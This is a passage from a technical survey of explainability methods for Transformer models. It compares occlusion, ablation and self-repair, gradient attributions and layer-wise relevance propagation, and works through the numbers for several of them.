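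In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways of removing tokens from the input of BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related model. They trained ten copies of each model on two tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and whether a phrase from a film review is positive (SST-2). They then used every method to remove the same randomly chosen 20, 50 or 80% of tokens, so any difference in accuracy comes from the method. Blocked attention and the mask token kept accuracy highest. On SST-2, replacing word vectors with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did, and deletion lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.72 points more than blocked attention did, plausibly because deletion renumbers the words. Averaging the prediction over substitutes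 proposed by a language model often gave an accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method.

Replacing words with the mask token works well for BERT because BERT saw that token constantly in pretraining. This result doesn't carry over to GPT-type models, where blocking attention to a word is the safer way to occlude it. Deleting a whole sentence or document is less disruptive than deleting a word because the remaining text is still grammatical, though a later "he" or "this result" may lose its referent.

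### Two words with the same evidence

No choice of method helps when two words carry the same evidence, like the dog's two eyes in an image. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities that the film sentence is negative:

| Words left in | Probability of "negative" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| "dull" and "tedious" | 0.96 | 3.18 |
| "tedious" only | 0.93 | 2.59 |
| "dull" only | 0.94 | 2.75 |
| Neither | 0.45 | −0.20 |

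Leave-one-out suggests that neither "dull" nor "tedious" matters, because removing them one at a time lowers the predicted probability by only 0.03 and 0.02. Yet removing both lowers it by 0.51. In log-odds, the single drops look larger, at 0.59 and 0.43, but their sum is still less than a third of the joint drop of 3.38. Leave-one-out can also overstate the importance of words that work only in combination. In "not bad", for example, removing one word can change the prediction more than removing both.

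Ordinary text contains a lot of this repetition. Reviews state their verdict several times, and documents found by a search engine often report the same fact.

### What the early studies found

Researchers were removing words to interpret neural networks before the Transformer was introduced. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased entries of word vectors, hidden units or whole words, and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. They used sentences from film reviews to compare three recurrent networks, which process text word by word and keep a running state. The score for erasing "masterpiece" was 104 in their best network, a bidirectional LSTM, and 3.3 in the plainest one. They attribute the difference to the LSTM's gates, which control what the state retains. However, their measure divides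 by the original log-likelihood, which is close to zero when a model is nearly certain, so some of the gap may only reflect confidence.

Their negative scores helped them find errors. For example, erasing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" improved the prediction. They also found redundancy in the model. With one set of pretrained word vectors, one of the 50 entries dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained, another entry became dominant, but removing both before retraining did not lower accuracy.

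Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the least important word as long as the prediction stays the same. A beam search finds the shortest remaining input, which should contain the important words. They tested the method on recurrent models for reading comprehension, sentence inference and questions about images. In one case, it reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

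Reading-comprehension questions shrank to 2.27 words on average. Crowd workers who saw the reduced questions scored 31.7 for overlap with the correct answer, compared with 80.6 for those who saw the full questions. Workers preferred a reduced question to an equally short random selection of its words only 53.7% of the time. The accompanying paragraph was still complete, so a model could predict a likely answer from it, and the result partly shows that the model needed very little of the question.

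A second example supports this reading. The question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph gave the practice grounds of two teams. "Broncos" had the lowest importance of any word and was removed first. Leave-one-out would also rank it low, and Feng and colleagues rightly count this as a fault of the model, not the method. The heat maps were also unstable. Removing one word from a question changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

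Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because ordinary training does not teach a model to be uncertain about fragments. They fine-tuned their models to give uncertain outputs on reduced inputs. Reduced questions then averaged 4.97 words, and accuracy on full questions did not fall.

Hase and colleagues make a more general objection, which also covers missingness bias in images. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and an explanation compares each word with the mask token. The importance of "good" is then the model's output for "good" minus its output for the mask. The training data never contained the mask, so the model's output for it depends on arbitrary factors such as the random seed. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but this score partly reflects those arbitrary factors.

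Hase and colleagues' remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a copy of each text to the training batch, with the same label but most of the tokens removed at random. Accuracy on partly removed texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on whole texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. The retraining also made explanations look worse. When Hase and colleagues used random search to find the tokens whose removal lowered confidence most, the drop was up to 24 points smaller in the retrained models. Some of the apparent success of explanations on ordinary models must therefore come from how those models react to unfamiliar inputs.

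Anyone who trains their own classifier can use this remedy but, like retraining the ResNet, it does not help explain a model that has already been trained.

### Fitting many removals at once

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, explain finished models by adapting LIME to the text supplied with a question. Each of the text's $d$ sources, usually sentences, has an even chance of staying in a given run, and the program deletes the rest. The linear model predicts the log-odds of the original response, whose probability is $f(v)$:

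$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}\approx b+\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i v_i ,$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ stayed and 0 if it went. The weight $w_i$ is the source's score.

Such a fit to all four versions of the film sentence gives "dull" a weight of 1.77 and "tedious" a weight of 1.61, which add up to the joint drop of 3.38. It finds the evidence that leave-one-out misses, as LIME does with the two eyes. Its prediction for each of the four log-odds is still off by 0.59, because a sum of weights can't represent that either word alone is enough.

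In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, ContextCite needed only 32 runs to score 98 sentences. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This works only if few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked that assumption on summaries and question answering by counting the sources whose removal changed the response's probability by at least a factor of two. They usually found only a few, even in long texts.

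The ContextCite paper tested its scores on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. One test removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured the drop in the response's log-probability. Another checked how well the summed weights predicted the effect of removing random sentences. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention weights and text similarity. Attention weights did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama but poorly on Phi.

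ContextCite also ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A planted instruction is an easy case because nothing else in the text would produce the same response.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) covers a harder case, in which a claim may come from the supplied documents or from what the model learned in training. The study uses AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to measure how well removal scores distinguish the two sources. Across six models, leave-one-out scored 0.541 to 0.667, and removing the entire context scored 0.619 to 0.751. ContextCite, tested on one model with 64 runs per claim, scored 0.507, with an uncertainty interval that included chance. The study's explanation is that removal changes little if another document or the model's memory can supply the same fact, whichever source the model used. Removing the entire context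 eliminates the other documents but not the model's memory, which is consistent with its higher but still modest scores.

This doesn't contradict the earlier tests. ContextCite predicts how a model's response changes when text is removed from its context, which is different from identifying where a claim came from. The difference matters in practice because a model may repeat a well-known fact from memory even when a document in its context contains that fact.

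*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) shows one way to turn removal scores into such a record. It keeps only the positive leave-one-out drops, divides each by their sum, and counts a source as used if its share is at least $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of sources. But at least one share always reaches the average, so a drop of 0.001 for one source would count as full support if the other sources had no effect. Requiring a minimum drop would prevent this.

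### Long contexts and generated reasoning

Leave-one-out on a report of 2,000 sentences takes 2,000 extra passes, each over nearly the whole report. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists three shortcuts from earlier work and studies how few model calls are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out values with a guarantee. One shortcut reuses the keys and values that the model computed for the text before the removed sentence, which is exact in a GPT-type model. Another replaces the model with a smaller one, so the scores are accurate only to the extent that the two models behave alike.

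The remaining shortcut, hierarchical search, tests large blocks first and then looks inside the promising ones. *TracLLM* (2025) likewise uses a guided search to find the texts behind an output, because Shapley values, which average a unit's effect over all combinations of the others, require too much computation on long inputs. Searching block by block handles repetition inside a block, but if two distant chapters state the same fact, removing either one changes little and the search may discard both.

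Occlusion can also miss a source's influence when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. To score a statement in a response, Cohen-Wang and colleagues vary the sources but keep the earlier part of the response fixed. Suppose a model reads an invoice, writes "the total is 420 euros" in its reasoning, and then answers that the invoice exceeds the limit. Removing the invoice hardly changes the answer's probability, because the total is still in the reasoning, so the invoice appears irrelevant even though the model got the total from it.

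One solution is to score the invoice's effect on the reasoning step and the reasoning step's effect on the answer separately. Another is to remove the invoice and have the model generate its reasoning again. This captures the entire effect, but each removal requires a full generation, repeated several times to average out random variation. Removing one reasoning step at a time may also leave its result elsewhere in the text, since written reasoning often restates intermediate results.

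### Removing a part of the model

Researchers can also occlude an attention head or a layer. They leave the text intact, replace the component's output during the run, and let the later layers use the replacement. This is called ablation, and it has three common forms. Zero ablation makes the component add nothing to the residual stream. Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over many texts, and resample ablation inserts its output on another text. Resample ablation is also called activation patching, especially when the other text differs from the original in one chosen respect, such as the name of a country.

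The three forms can give different answers because they remove different amounts of information. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put them on one scale. Suppose a neuron has the value $a=6$ on a true statement and 2 on a version of it that is false. The midpoint is $m=4$, and any inserted value $v$ corresponds to a dose

$$\lambda=\frac{v-m}{a-m}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the signal of the false statement. Zero ablation gives a dose of (0 − 4)/(6 − 4) = −2, so it pushes the neuron twice as far towards "false" as a false statement would. If the neuron's average over many texts is 5, mean ablation gives a dose of 0.5, which leaves half the signal in place. With resampling, the dose depends on the other text.

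The ablations also differ in how they affect the final layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its size. Removing a component usually shrinks the stream, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the change in the correct token's logit (its score before the softmax) when nothing else responds:

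$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Here $S'$ is the factor after ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own contribution. If the logit was 15, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the logit falls by 0.21 rather than 0.5. Among the tokens where one head of Pythia-160M, a small language model, contributed most, $S/S'$ exceeded 1 on 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even though the head had contributed positively to it.

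A method's name doesn't always identify the ablation it performs. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) "mean-ablates" heads by making each token attend equally to itself and all earlier tokens. This averages over the current text rather than a dataset, so the head still passes on some information about its input.

Patching from a matched text suits a narrow question, such as whether a head carries the country's name. Mean ablation is a reasonable default when no matched text exists. Resampling from unrelated texts requires several donor texts because the effect varies widely from one to another.

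### How later layers compensate

Another problem with ablation is that the rest of the model responds to it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the top token's logit while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because later layers also lose an input.

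The experiment used 1,209 factual prompts and replaced each layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the same answer. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading token's logit, lowered it less after the ablation. At middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, the random switching-off of units during training, which had earlier been suggested as the cause of such backup.

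Rushing and Nanda confirmed the effect for single heads in several model families on general text, but found it far less regular. Repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original loss, so correcting ablation scores by a fixed percentage would be a mistake. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to layer normalisation alone, which involves no backup component.

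The amount of repair may also depend on model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads that retrieve the name triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the predicted name and now had less to suppress, 0.51 from increased contributions elsewhere, and the rest from normalisation.

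They then compared six Pythia models at an equal loss of 0.5 logits. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, restored slightly more than it had lost, while the largest, with 12 billion, was still short by 0.38 logits. The largest model's suppression heads normally subtract only about 0.2 logits, compared with 1.1 in the smallest, so it has less suppression to release. This trend covers only one task and one kind of head. The 70% in the Chinchilla model, which is not small, was measured on whole layers and factual recall. Still, the trend is a reason not to assume that a repair rate measured on a small model holds for a large one.

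Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that "backup" components lie idle until something breaks. They gradually varied the ablation dose on true-or-false questions in four models. If a component switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Instead, 68 of the 81 later directions that the ablated neurons could affect responded in proportion to the dose. Most of the 68 already opposed the signal to some degree in the intact model, so weakening the signal weakened the opposition. The proportional response holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and the directions came from a list chosen for writing words about truth, so the share that respond this way may differ elsewhere.

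Layers also often oppose each other in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to write a vector that partly reverses the previous layer's. When they removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer could switch to reinforcing that contribution. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern between adjacent layers, yet GPT-2 XL repaired itself in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, so this can't be the only mechanism of self-repair.

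*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that compensation also occurs in a vision model that is only partly a Transformer. The controls replaced a block's output with random changes of the same size, and the compensation depended on what the block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

Anyone who ranks heads by ablation should therefore also measure the direct effect. If a head has a large direct effect but a small total effect, later components probably compensate for its removal, which can be tested by ablating it together with the heads that respond. A head with a small direct effect and a large total effect works through later components. If both effects are small, the head may still be one of several that do the same job earlier in the model. The direct effect is a poor guide there, and only ablating the heads as a group will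 reveal their role.

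## Gradient maps and relevance propagation

Occlusion takes at least one forward pass for every region or word it tests. Gradient methods and relevance propagation score all parts of the input together, often in a single backward pass. Both run on Transformers, though relevance propagation needs some adaptation. On a convolutional network, the scores could often be read as each part's share of the output. Layer normalisation and attention, which AlexNet lacks, mainly determine whether the scores can still be read that way on a Transformer.

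### Four ways to use a gradient

Let $f$ be the output to explain, such as a class score before the softmax, and let $x_i$ be one number in the input. Saliency is the absolute value of the gradient, $|\partial f/\partial x_i|$. Gradient times input, $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, can be positive or negative. If $f$ were a weighted sum of the inputs, this product would equal $x_i$'s contribution to $f$.

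The other two methods average over many gradients. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input $m$ times and averages the gradients of the noisy copies. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline $x'$, for instance a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

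In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over a few dozen steps. The scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, apart from the approximation error.

A one-variable example shows how the four methods differ. Suppose the score is $f(x)=\min(x,1)$, which rises with the evidence $x$ until $x=1$ and then stays flat, and the input is 2. The gradient there is zero, so saliency and gradient times input are both zero. SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 1 gives about 0.16, because about 16% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1. For integrated gradients from a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full score.

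### Patches, saturated softmax and words

A ViT uses a learned linear map $W$ to turn the pixels $x_p$ of each patch $p$ into a token. If $g_p$ is the gradient with respect to that token, the gradient with respect to the pixels is $W^{T}g_p$. Neighbouring patches have different $g_p$ and share no pixels, so the saliency map can jump at their border, and a grid in it is not evidence of a grid in the image. AlexNet's first-layer filters overlap, which smooths such jumps. Part of the texture inside each patch of a ViT's map comes from the filters in $W$. Summing gradient times input over a patch's pixels removes this texture and gives one signed number per patch, $g_p^{T}Wx_p$.

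The gradients of a ViT are also noisy. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) attribute this to gradient shattering, in which the gradient of a deep network changes erratically between nearby inputs. On ViT-B/16, SmoothGrad was no better than a random ordering at separating relevant from irrelevant pixels, even after they tuned its noise level. They saw no such noise in language models and suspect that this is related to the discrete input.

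Softmax causes a different problem when it saturates. If a head gives one token a weight of 0.999, the derivative of that weight with respect to the token's own match with the query is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. The gradient still passes through the token's value, so the map shows what the head copied but almost nothing about why it attended there. The softmax at the model's output saturates in the same way, which is another reason to explain the score that goes into it rather than the probability. If the probability must be explained, Achtibat and colleagues suggest first dividing the scores by a larger temperature to flatten the distribution.

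For text, the program computes gradients with respect to the word vectors and sums the entries for each token. Integrated gradients also needs a baseline. Text has no blank word, so programs use a vector of zeros, the mask token or the padding token. Almost none of the points between such a baseline and the real text correspond to words, and the model was not trained on anything like them. The scores still add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, so a correct total is not evidence that the model behaved sensibly along the path. The objection that Hase and colleagues raised against the mask token in occlusion also applies to the baseline. Running the method with two baselines at least shows how much the ranking depends on the choice.

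### How a normalisation breaks conservation

Relevance propagation is meant to conserve its total from layer to layer. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, used this requirement to test gradient times input on Transformers. The method is itself a propagation rule. If $R(y_j)$ is the score of a component's output $y_j$, the chain rule gives its inputs

$$R(x_i)=x_i\sum_j\frac{R(y_j)}{y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i},$$

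and one can check component by component whether the total survives.

Gradient times input, summed over all inputs, is $\sum_i x_i\,\partial y/\partial x_i$, the rate at which $y$ grows when all inputs grow by the same percentage. In a ReLU network without bias terms, making every input 1% larger makes the output 1% larger, so the sum equals the output. The output of layer normalisation does not scale with its inputs in this way.

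The token vector $x=(3,1,2)$ has a mean of 2, from which its entries deviate by 1, −1 and 0. The variance is the average squared deviation, 2/3, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.816. Without the learned scaling, the first normalised output is 1/0.816 = 1.22.

| | Entry 3 | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the first output | 0.204 | 0.204 | −0.408 | |
| Gradient times input | 0.61 | 0.20 | −0.82 | 0 |
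| Gradient, standard deviation held fixed | 0.816 | −0.408 | −0.408 | |
| Gradient times input, standard deviation held fixed | 2.45 | −0.41 | −0.82 | 1.22 |

The ordinary scores add up to zero, though the output is 1.22. This happens for every input, because scaling the input vector doesn't change the output. Doubling the vector to (6, 2, 4), for example, doubles both the deviations and the standard deviation, so the output stays at 1.22. Real implementations add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance, which leaves a fraction $\epsilon/(\epsilon+\mathrm{Var})$ of the relevance. With $\epsilon$ at one millionth, that fraction is 0.0000015 in the example.

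Holding the standard deviation fixed turns the normalisation into a weighted sum and restores the total, but it doesn't guarantee sensible shares. Adding 100 to every entry changes none of the outputs, yet the shares become 84.1, −41.2 and −41.6, which also add up to 1.22. Subtracting the mean causes this, so RMSNorm, which omits that step and is used in many language models, does not have this particular fault.

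In a whole Transformer, the residual stream carries relevance around most normalisations. It does not bypass the last one, between the final layer and the classifier, so the gradient-times-input scores of the class token's vector just before that normalisation sum to almost zero. In earlier layers, the sum can be positive or negative.

Integrated gradients can also fail. If everything that enters a normalisation has a baseline of zero, the output jumps to 1.22 within roughly the first thousandth of the path and then stays there. Twenty equal steps miss the jump, so the scores in the example add up to only about 0.001. Comparing this sum with $f(x)-f(x')$ reveals the error.

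### The same test on an attention head

As an example, suppose an attention head attends to two tokens with values 1 and −1 and keys equal to those values. A third token supplies the query, 1. Multiplying the query by each key gives scores of 1 and −1, which softmax turns into weights of 0.881 and 0.119, so the output is 0.881 − 0.119 = 0.762.

Gradient times input assigns a score of 1.091 to the first token, 0.091 to the second and 0.420 to the query. These add up to 1.602, more than twice the output. If all three inputs grow by 1%, the output grows by about 2.1%, because the values grow and the attention weights become more unequal. The second token gets a positive score even though its value of −1 lowered the output.

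Ali and colleagues derived the general surplus. Let $x_i$ be the attended tokens, $x'_j$ the tokens that supply the queries, and $q_j$ the matches for query $j$ before the softmax. Then

$$\sum_i R(x_i)+\sum_j R(x'_j)=\sum_j R(y_j)+2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_j,x)^{T}\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j},$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_j$ is the covariance when the attention weights of query $j$ serve as probabilities. In the example the covariance is 0.42 and the surplus 0.84. It will rarely be zero, because the model computes the matches from the tokens themselves. Depending on its sign, a head counts for too much or too little in the final map.

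### Reading the attention weights instead

Attention weights already connect tokens to one another, so it is tempting to skip the backward pass and read them off. A single layer's weights cover only one step. Attention rollout multiplies the layers together:

$$R_k=(I+\bar A_k)\,R_{k-1},\qquad R_0=I .$$

Here $\bar A_k$ is layer $k$'s attention averaged over its heads, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection. Implementations usually rescale each row to sum to one. In a ViT, the class token's row of the result gives a score for each patch.

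Attention weights are appealing as explanations because they are part of the model's computation and take no extra computation to obtain. If a head gives a token zero weight, that token passes nothing directly through the head to the position being computed. Achtibat and colleagues note that some attention maps are good enough to segment the objects in a picture. Attention weights also did well on one of the two models in the ContextCite tests.

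Attention weights have several flaws as an explanation of the output. A weight sets how much of a value a head takes, but a large weight on a value near zero adds nothing. Rollout leaves out the feed-forward layers and assumes that the residual connection and the attention layer matter equally. Its map is also the same for every class, so it cannot explain why the model chose "dog" over "cat". In GPT-type models, the first token can attend only to itself, so weight that reaches it never leaves, and each multiplication moves more weight towards the start of the text. This may be why a rollout ranking did worse than a random one when Achtibat and colleagues tested next-word prediction on Llama 2.

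The debate over whether attention weights explain predictions began with recurrent networks that had an attention layer. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued that quite different weights can often produce almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that the existence of other weights doesn't make the learned ones uninformative, since training might never produce the alternatives. Both points also apply to Transformers. The weights are evidence about where information can travel, but explaining what raised a particular score requires a measure that depends on that score.

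### Three ways to carry relevance through attention

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) is an early application of relevance propagation to the Transformer. It scored attention heads and stopped the backward pass there, so it produced no relevance map of the input. Continuing to the input requires rules for propagating relevance through the softmax and the product of attention weights and values.

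Chefer, Gur and Wolf proposed two hybrids in 2021, which Achtibat and colleagues describe. The first passes relevance back as if softmax were not there, rescales the results to keep the total, multiplies each attention map's relevance by its gradient, and feeds the positive part into rollout. The second drops the relevance and uses

$$\bar A=\mathrm{mean\ over\ heads}\big[(\nabla A\odot A)^{+}\big],$$

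where $\nabla A$ is the gradient of the chosen score with respect to the attention weights and the plus sign removes negative entries. The gradient makes the map specific to a class, which cures rollout's most obvious defect. Neither version can report evidence against the class, and the scores no longer add up to anything in particular.

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the standard deviation in each normalisation as constants. Each attention head is then a weighted sum, so the basic rule of Bach and colleagues applies, with attention weights in place of learned ones. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. The programmer can implement it without special code for the rules by detaching the attention weights and standard deviations, so that no gradient flows through them, and then computing gradient times input. On film reviews this took 0.012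 seconds per text, compared with 0.017 for the unmodified gradient.

The first test compared the summed scores with the model's output. The sums followed the output closely on film reviews and handwritten digits, while those from gradient times input ran almost opposite to it on the digits. The second test started from a text of "unknown" tokens, restored the words from the highest score down, and averaged the probability of the correct class along the way. On the SST-2 film reviews, a random order gave 0.664 and gradient times input 0.847. Fixing only the attention weights raised the average to 0.855, fixing only the normalisations to 0.907, and fixing both to 0.908. Most of the improvement on SST-2 therefore came from the normalisation repair, and on IMDB, another set of reviews, the attention repair alone made the result slightly worse. When the least relevant words were removed first,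 the two repairs together were clearly better than either alone. None of the experiments on the nine datasets used a plain ViT. The digit images were cut into irregular pieces and passed through a Transformer for graphs.

The sums still differed slightly from the output, which Ali and colleagues attribute to bias terms in the linear layers. The feed-forward layers may also contribute. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that these early implementations had no relevance rule for the activation function in these layers and used its gradient instead. For GELU, gradient times input generally doesn't equal the output. At an input of 1, the output is 0.84 but gradient times input is 1.08. At an input of −1, the output is −0.16 but gradient times input is +0.08, which has the wrong sign. The usual remedy is to pass relevance through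 the activation function unchanged, since it has one input and one output.

AttnLRP, a method by Achtibat and colleagues, includes that remedy and also propagates relevance into the attention weights. $Z$ denotes the matches, $A$ the weights after softmax, and $O=AV$ the head's output. The backward pass has three steps.

1. At $O=AV$, each product of a weight and a value receives relevance in proportion to its share of the output, and the rule divides it equally between the two.
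2. At the softmax, the match $Z_i$ receives $Z_i\,(R_{A_i}-A_i\sum_k R_{A_k})$, which comes from a linear approximation around the actual matches.
3. At the product of queries and keys that produces $Z$, each side again receives half.

In the small head, the values and the attention weights each receive 0.381 of the 0.762. Only 0.210 of the attention weights' share passes back through the softmax. The remaining 0.171 goes to the constant term of the linear approximation, so no token receives it.

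| Method | First token (value 1) | Second token (value −1) | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.091 | 0.091 | 0.420 | 1.602 |
| CP-LRP | 0.881 | −0.119 | 0 | 0.762 |
| AttnLRP | 0.493 | −0.007 | 0.105 | 0.591 |

Achtibat and colleagues defend the constant term by pointing out that softmax gives each of $N$ tokens a weight of $1/N$ even when all match scores are zero, so part of its output doesn't depend on the input. Forcing the relevance of that part onto the inputs can also make the computation numerically unstable. If a match score of zero receives relevance, the next rule divides by that zero, or by a tiny constant in its place. The two rules from earlier work that force relevance onto the inputs in this way produced scores of up to $10^{15}$ when Llama 2 was given a question about Mount Everest, while scores from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

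For ViTs, they replace the basic rule in the linear layers with the $\gamma$-rule, which gives extra weight to contributions that agree with the sign of the output. In the earlier example, where contributions of 3, 2 and −1 received 6, 4 and −2, setting $\gamma=0.25$ weights the positive contributions by a quarter more and changes the shares to 5.71, 3.81 and −1.52. The total stays the same, but the positive and negative scores that would otherwise nearly cancel are smaller.

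On ViT-B/16, the $\gamma$-rule mattered far more than the treatment of softmax. Achtibat and colleagues removed pixels in order of relevance, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and measured the gap between the two resulting curves. CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the basic rule and 6.06 with the $\gamma$-rule, while AttnLRP with the $\gamma$-rule scored 6.19. They recommend bypassing the softmax on ordinary ViTs when speed matters. However, $\gamma$ has to be tuned for each model, and the maps deserve some suspicion because their appearance depends on that setting.

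AttnLRP had a clearer lead on language models. For next-word prediction on Llama 2, CP-LRP scored 7.85 and AttnLRP 10.93. Only about half of that gain came from attention, since replacing only CP-LRP's attention rules with AttnLRP's gave 9.49. The rest came from how AttnLRP handles Llama's feed-forward layers, which multiply two vectors that both depend on the input. Ali and colleagues had not proposed a rule for such layers, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to them for the comparison by holding one of the vectors fixed.

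### How much relevance reaches the input

Achtibat and colleagues present AttnLRP as a method that conserves relevance. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *HiLRP*, which presents a method for image Transformers that shrink their token grid from stage to stage. In their comparison, AttnLRP's attention rule retained 0.29 of the relevance and CP-LRP's retained 0.82.

The two papers count relevance differently. Achtibat and colleagues include the relevance that the constant terms absorb and regard it as "preserved, rather than lost". Nishankar and colleagues add up the relevance that arrives and divide it by the score it is meant to explain. In the small head, the first count comes to the full 0.762 and the second to 0.591, or 78%. Such losses recur in every layer, although the residual stream carries part of the relevance past them.

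For someone who reads a heat map as a breakdown of the score, the second count is the relevant one, and by that count AttnLRP's map leaves much of the score unexplained. CP-LRP's total comes closer to the score, but it does so because the method ignores how the attention weights were computed. It therefore assigns zero relevance to the query in the example, even though the query determines the output's sign. Changing the query from 1 to −1 would swap the attention weights and change the output from 0.762 to −0.762.

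HiLRP uses CP-LRP's attention rule, and it also retains only part of the score at the pixels. The fraction was 0.77 for Swin-B, 0.38 for PVT-v2 and 0.13 for EfficientViT-B1. The last figure is below the 0.29 for which Nishankar and colleagues criticize AttnLRP. They claim exact conservation only for tokens and attribute the deviation at the pixels to the $\gamma$-rule in the patch embedding and early convolutions. Any pixel map also omits the relevance assigned to the position embeddings and the class token. The fraction retained is a useful check on one implementation, but it can't be used to rank methods across models.

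They report that CP-LRP's rule somewhat reduces accuracy in locating the object on ViT-B, where 70% of HiLRP's maps peaked inside the object, compared with 78% of AttnLRP's. On DeiT-B, HiLRP scored higher, with 90% to AttnLRP's 84%. With 100 images per model, differences of this size could be due to chance.

Nishankar and colleagues' more useful finding for practice is that missing rules can make the relevance totals wrong without any visible sign in the maps. They applied AttnLRP to five image Transformers with windowed, pooled or linear attention, and used ordinary gradients wherever no rule existed. The relevance at the input added up to zero on four of them, as the normalisation of (3, 1, 2) would predict, and to 3.08 times the score on Swin-B. On EfficientViT-B2, 93% of the maps that added up to zero still peaked inside the object, because a map can peak in a sensible place whatever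 its sum. One cause of missing rules is that a popular model library defines its own versions of the normalisation layers, so a program that replaces the standard layer can miss them without raising an error. HiLRP stops if any normalisation runs without its rule. In other software, printing the total relevance after each stage, next to the score, would catch the same mistake.

### Relevance compared with leave-one-out

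In a purely linear network, relevance propagation gives exactly the leave-one-out values from one backward pass. If it came close to those values on a Transformer, it would save thousands of forward passes on a long text. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests this on BERT, computing the leave-one-out scores by blocking attention to one token at a time.

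On SST film reviews, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP, 0.08 for rollout and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two relevance methods scored 0.26 and 0.25, and the others were near zero. You and colleagues switched between the two methods' rules layer by layer and found that fixing the attention weights helped most in the middle and later layers. They suspect the linear approximation of the softmax is the reason. When all matches are large and similar, attention is nearly uniform and the approximation barely distinguishes the tokens, even if removing one would change the output a great deal.

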